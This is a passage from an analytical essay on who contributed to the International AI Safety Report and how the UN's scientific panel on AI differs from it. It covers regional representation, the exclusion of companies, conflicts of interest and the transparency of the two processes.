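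The main reply in the same paper is that including more countries makes a report slower and less focused. Many governments worry less about the dangers of the most advanced systems than about missing out on the economic benefits. Pouget and colleagues think this may be true of China and France as well as of poorer countries. If these governments helped to run the report, they would want it to cover their concerns. This would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the US might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. But a narrow report may frustrate the other governments, and without their support its findings may not lead to much action.

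Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, while independent scientists at another body would assess advanced AI every year. Pouget and colleagues wanted the second report to include more of the world than the UK's 2024 panel had.

Speed is a good reason not to seat 190 countries, but a weaker reason for choosing the particular 30 that the UK invited. A panel with fewer European members and more African ones would have produced about as many comments for the Secretariat to collate. It might have pushed for a wider scope, but Bengio had the final say on scope and could have refused.

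Chinasa Okolo, one of the report's writers, wrote about bias in AI systems and their poor coverage of non-Western languages and cultures. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, Okolo (2024) called for better international cooperation before the full report came out, "particularly by including governments, researchers, and civil society advocates from the Global South" (broadly, the world's poorer countries). She did not criticise the panel or say that anyone had excluded these groups. Her work on the report shows that these groups' concerns could reach the text through a writer as well as through a nominee. But Bengio admitted in his closing note that the next edition should say more about the "AI Divide", which keeps people around the world from benefiting equally.

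### Companies

Bengio kept companies out of the interim process to avoid conflicts of interest. But the nominees of Japan, Mexico and the Philippines worked for companies, and they could comment on the full draft.

Bengio probably meant the exclusion to cover only people he could choose, and governments picked the nominees. The three men also represented their countries, not their employers. None of those employers was a leading developer of general-purpose AI, so a company like OpenAI had no chance through the panel to soften a passage about its own products. Still, an executive nominated by a government keeps his commercial interests, and Sony, which employed Japan's nominee, does its own AI research.

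Keeping companies out also had a disadvantage because, as Bengio acknowledged, they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had published research that the report cites. (Asterisks in the reference list apparently mark industry sources, including works from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.) According to Pouget and colleagues, much of the most current data on what frontier systems can do and how people use them is proprietary, and the process had no way to include it. Inviting companies would have solved only part of this problem, since they could still have chosen which data to share.

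### Civil society and human rights

Bengio consulted a "very limited set" of civil society organisations for the interim report. When he promised to broaden the input to the full report, he invited companies and civil society but did not mention the wider public.

Ciarán Seoighe's request for a discussion of human rights assessments is the closest any panel member came to complaining about missing subjects. Bengio had people he could have asked to write about them. Andrea Monti, Italy's nominee, taught digital law, and Bengio's senior advisers included the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Computer scientists outnumbered them, but the omission probably had more to do with the deadline and the report's technical focus than with a lack of expertise.

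### The missing register of interests

There seems to be no public register of interests for the nominees, the writers or the senior advisers, though one would be the obvious way to provide the transparency that the UK government's rules call for. The contributor list gives affiliations but does not mention shares, consulting fees or research grants.

This gap matters for the academics too. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article on the UN's later panel, that industry funds AI research heavily, which skews it towards commercial applications. A professor with a large grant from an AI company could have a stronger interest in the report's findings than an executive at a small data firm, and the published list would not reveal the grant.

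The UK was no more open a year later, when it had more time. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes the government's plan in April 2025 to award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, Bengio's institute, for work on the next edition. The government's first reason was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's Chair. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed. Kahl says he is questioning the institutions and not accusing Bengio of anything.

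### More reviewers, fewer subjects

Bengio kept his promise to seek wider input. The contributor lists of the two later editions include many more outside organisations, among them the companies he had kept out in 2024.

| Outside organisations named | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society and other bodies | 5 | 19 | 30 |

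Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both the 2025 and 2026 editions, while OpenAI reviewed only the 2026 one. The Chinese developer Zhipu is listed as a reviewer only in 2025. The 2026 edition drew on more organisations from Africa and Asia, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies, Kenya's Qhala and India's Digital Futures Lab.

"Civil society" is a loose label in these lists, covering the Royal Society, the US research organisation RAND, and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The Secretariat may also have approached more groups than the lists show. AI Forum New Zealand counted 80 invited organisations for the 2025 report, which names only 33. Either most of those invited did not respond, or some preferred not to be named.

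Australia and New Zealand both gained contributors from the change. Each had one contributor to the interim report, its nominee. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists four Australian contributors to the full report besides the nominee: the government's temporary AI expert group, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, and Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy. New Zealand added the AI Forum, which also reviewed the second edition.

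But reviewers only comment on a draft, and the report covered fewer subjects as the number of reviewers grew. Bengio and colleagues restricted the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In 2024 Bengio had promised more on the environment and hoped to expand the discussion of the AI divide, which no longer has its own section. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety for the Global South is "closely tied to inclusion" and called for fair access to computing power and data.

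Bengio and colleagues say the narrower report is meant to complement broader assessments, including those of the UN's new scientific panel. This is close to the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues recommended. It also means that anyone who wants an international report on human rights or inequality now has to look mainly to the UN.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and chose its members very differently from the UK. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The UN assessed the applicants for expertise, then for balance across disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February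 2026. Euronews (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the US and Paraguay against, although two of the 40 were American.

The next table compares the two panels by region, using the countries given in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| UN regional group | Interim report's panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 10 |
| Africa | 3 | 8 |
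| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 |
| EU and UN nominees | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 40 |

Africa gained the most representation on the UN's panel. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women, compared with nine of the 32 nominees in 2024. China, Germany and the US have two members each, the most the UN allows. Ireland, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine are among the countries that had nominees in 2024 but have no member now.

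The UN counts people by nationality, which makes its panel look less Western than a count by workplace would. Of the eight African members, three work at universities in the US, Canada and Switzerland, and a fourth is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded a research centre in Burkina Faso. Hoda Heidari, who helped write the interim report, counts as Iran's member but works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. These researchers may know their home countries' problems well, but they don't have to work with the computers and budgets available there.

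The open call largely answers the complaint that the host's invitations decided who could take part, but it took influence away from governments in the Global South. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. No panel can fully satisfy both those who want governments represented and those who want scientists to be independent of them, but in this respect the UK's method, in which each government sent someone, was closer to what the developing countries wanted.

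Unlike Bengio in 2024, the UN appointed company researchers to its panel. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended an open call, a slate chosen by the Secretary-General, and a ban on experts with direct ties to industry or government. The UN adopted all but the ban. The company researchers may help the panel understand systems that outsiders cannot study, though their employers can still keep data confidential.

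The UN panel has more obvious expertise in rights and ethics than the 2024 panel. Its members include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. The members elected the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa as co-chair.

Bengio is the other co-chair, so he has led both projects, although this time the members elected him and he shares the post. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee in 2024, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee, is the only other person from the 2024 panel with a role in the UN's. Gill's office does its own policy work on AI, much as the UK institute did, and Oweke says governments had not wanted to put the office in charge of the secretariat. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the panel's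 findings.

The panel's first report drew criticism of the way it handled disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that it presents a smooth consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". The interim report was better in this respect, since it printed Seoighe's objections under his name. They also say that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members, and that it gives no clear account of how the panel chose its topics. In a second article, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, list the panel's "structural opacity" among their objections to its first thematic brief. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended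 creating the panel.)

The UN has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the UK had in 2024. Members of its AI panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl says the UN assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone, and agreed on safeguards such as recusal where necessary. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine still raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

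The panel had not published the declarations when its first report came out in July 2026, so the public could not check them. Tucker and colleagues add that the report lists the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each contribution. They stress that this is not evidence of capture.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed's (2026) investigation for the newspaper Byline Times, reported on 25 September that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement described in the headline goes further than anything the UK has said about the contributors to its report, but it doesn't show that a donor influenced a finding. Members may have declared their conflicts, and the UN may have dealt with them. Readers could judge this for themselves if the declarations were public. The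 European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to be equally open.
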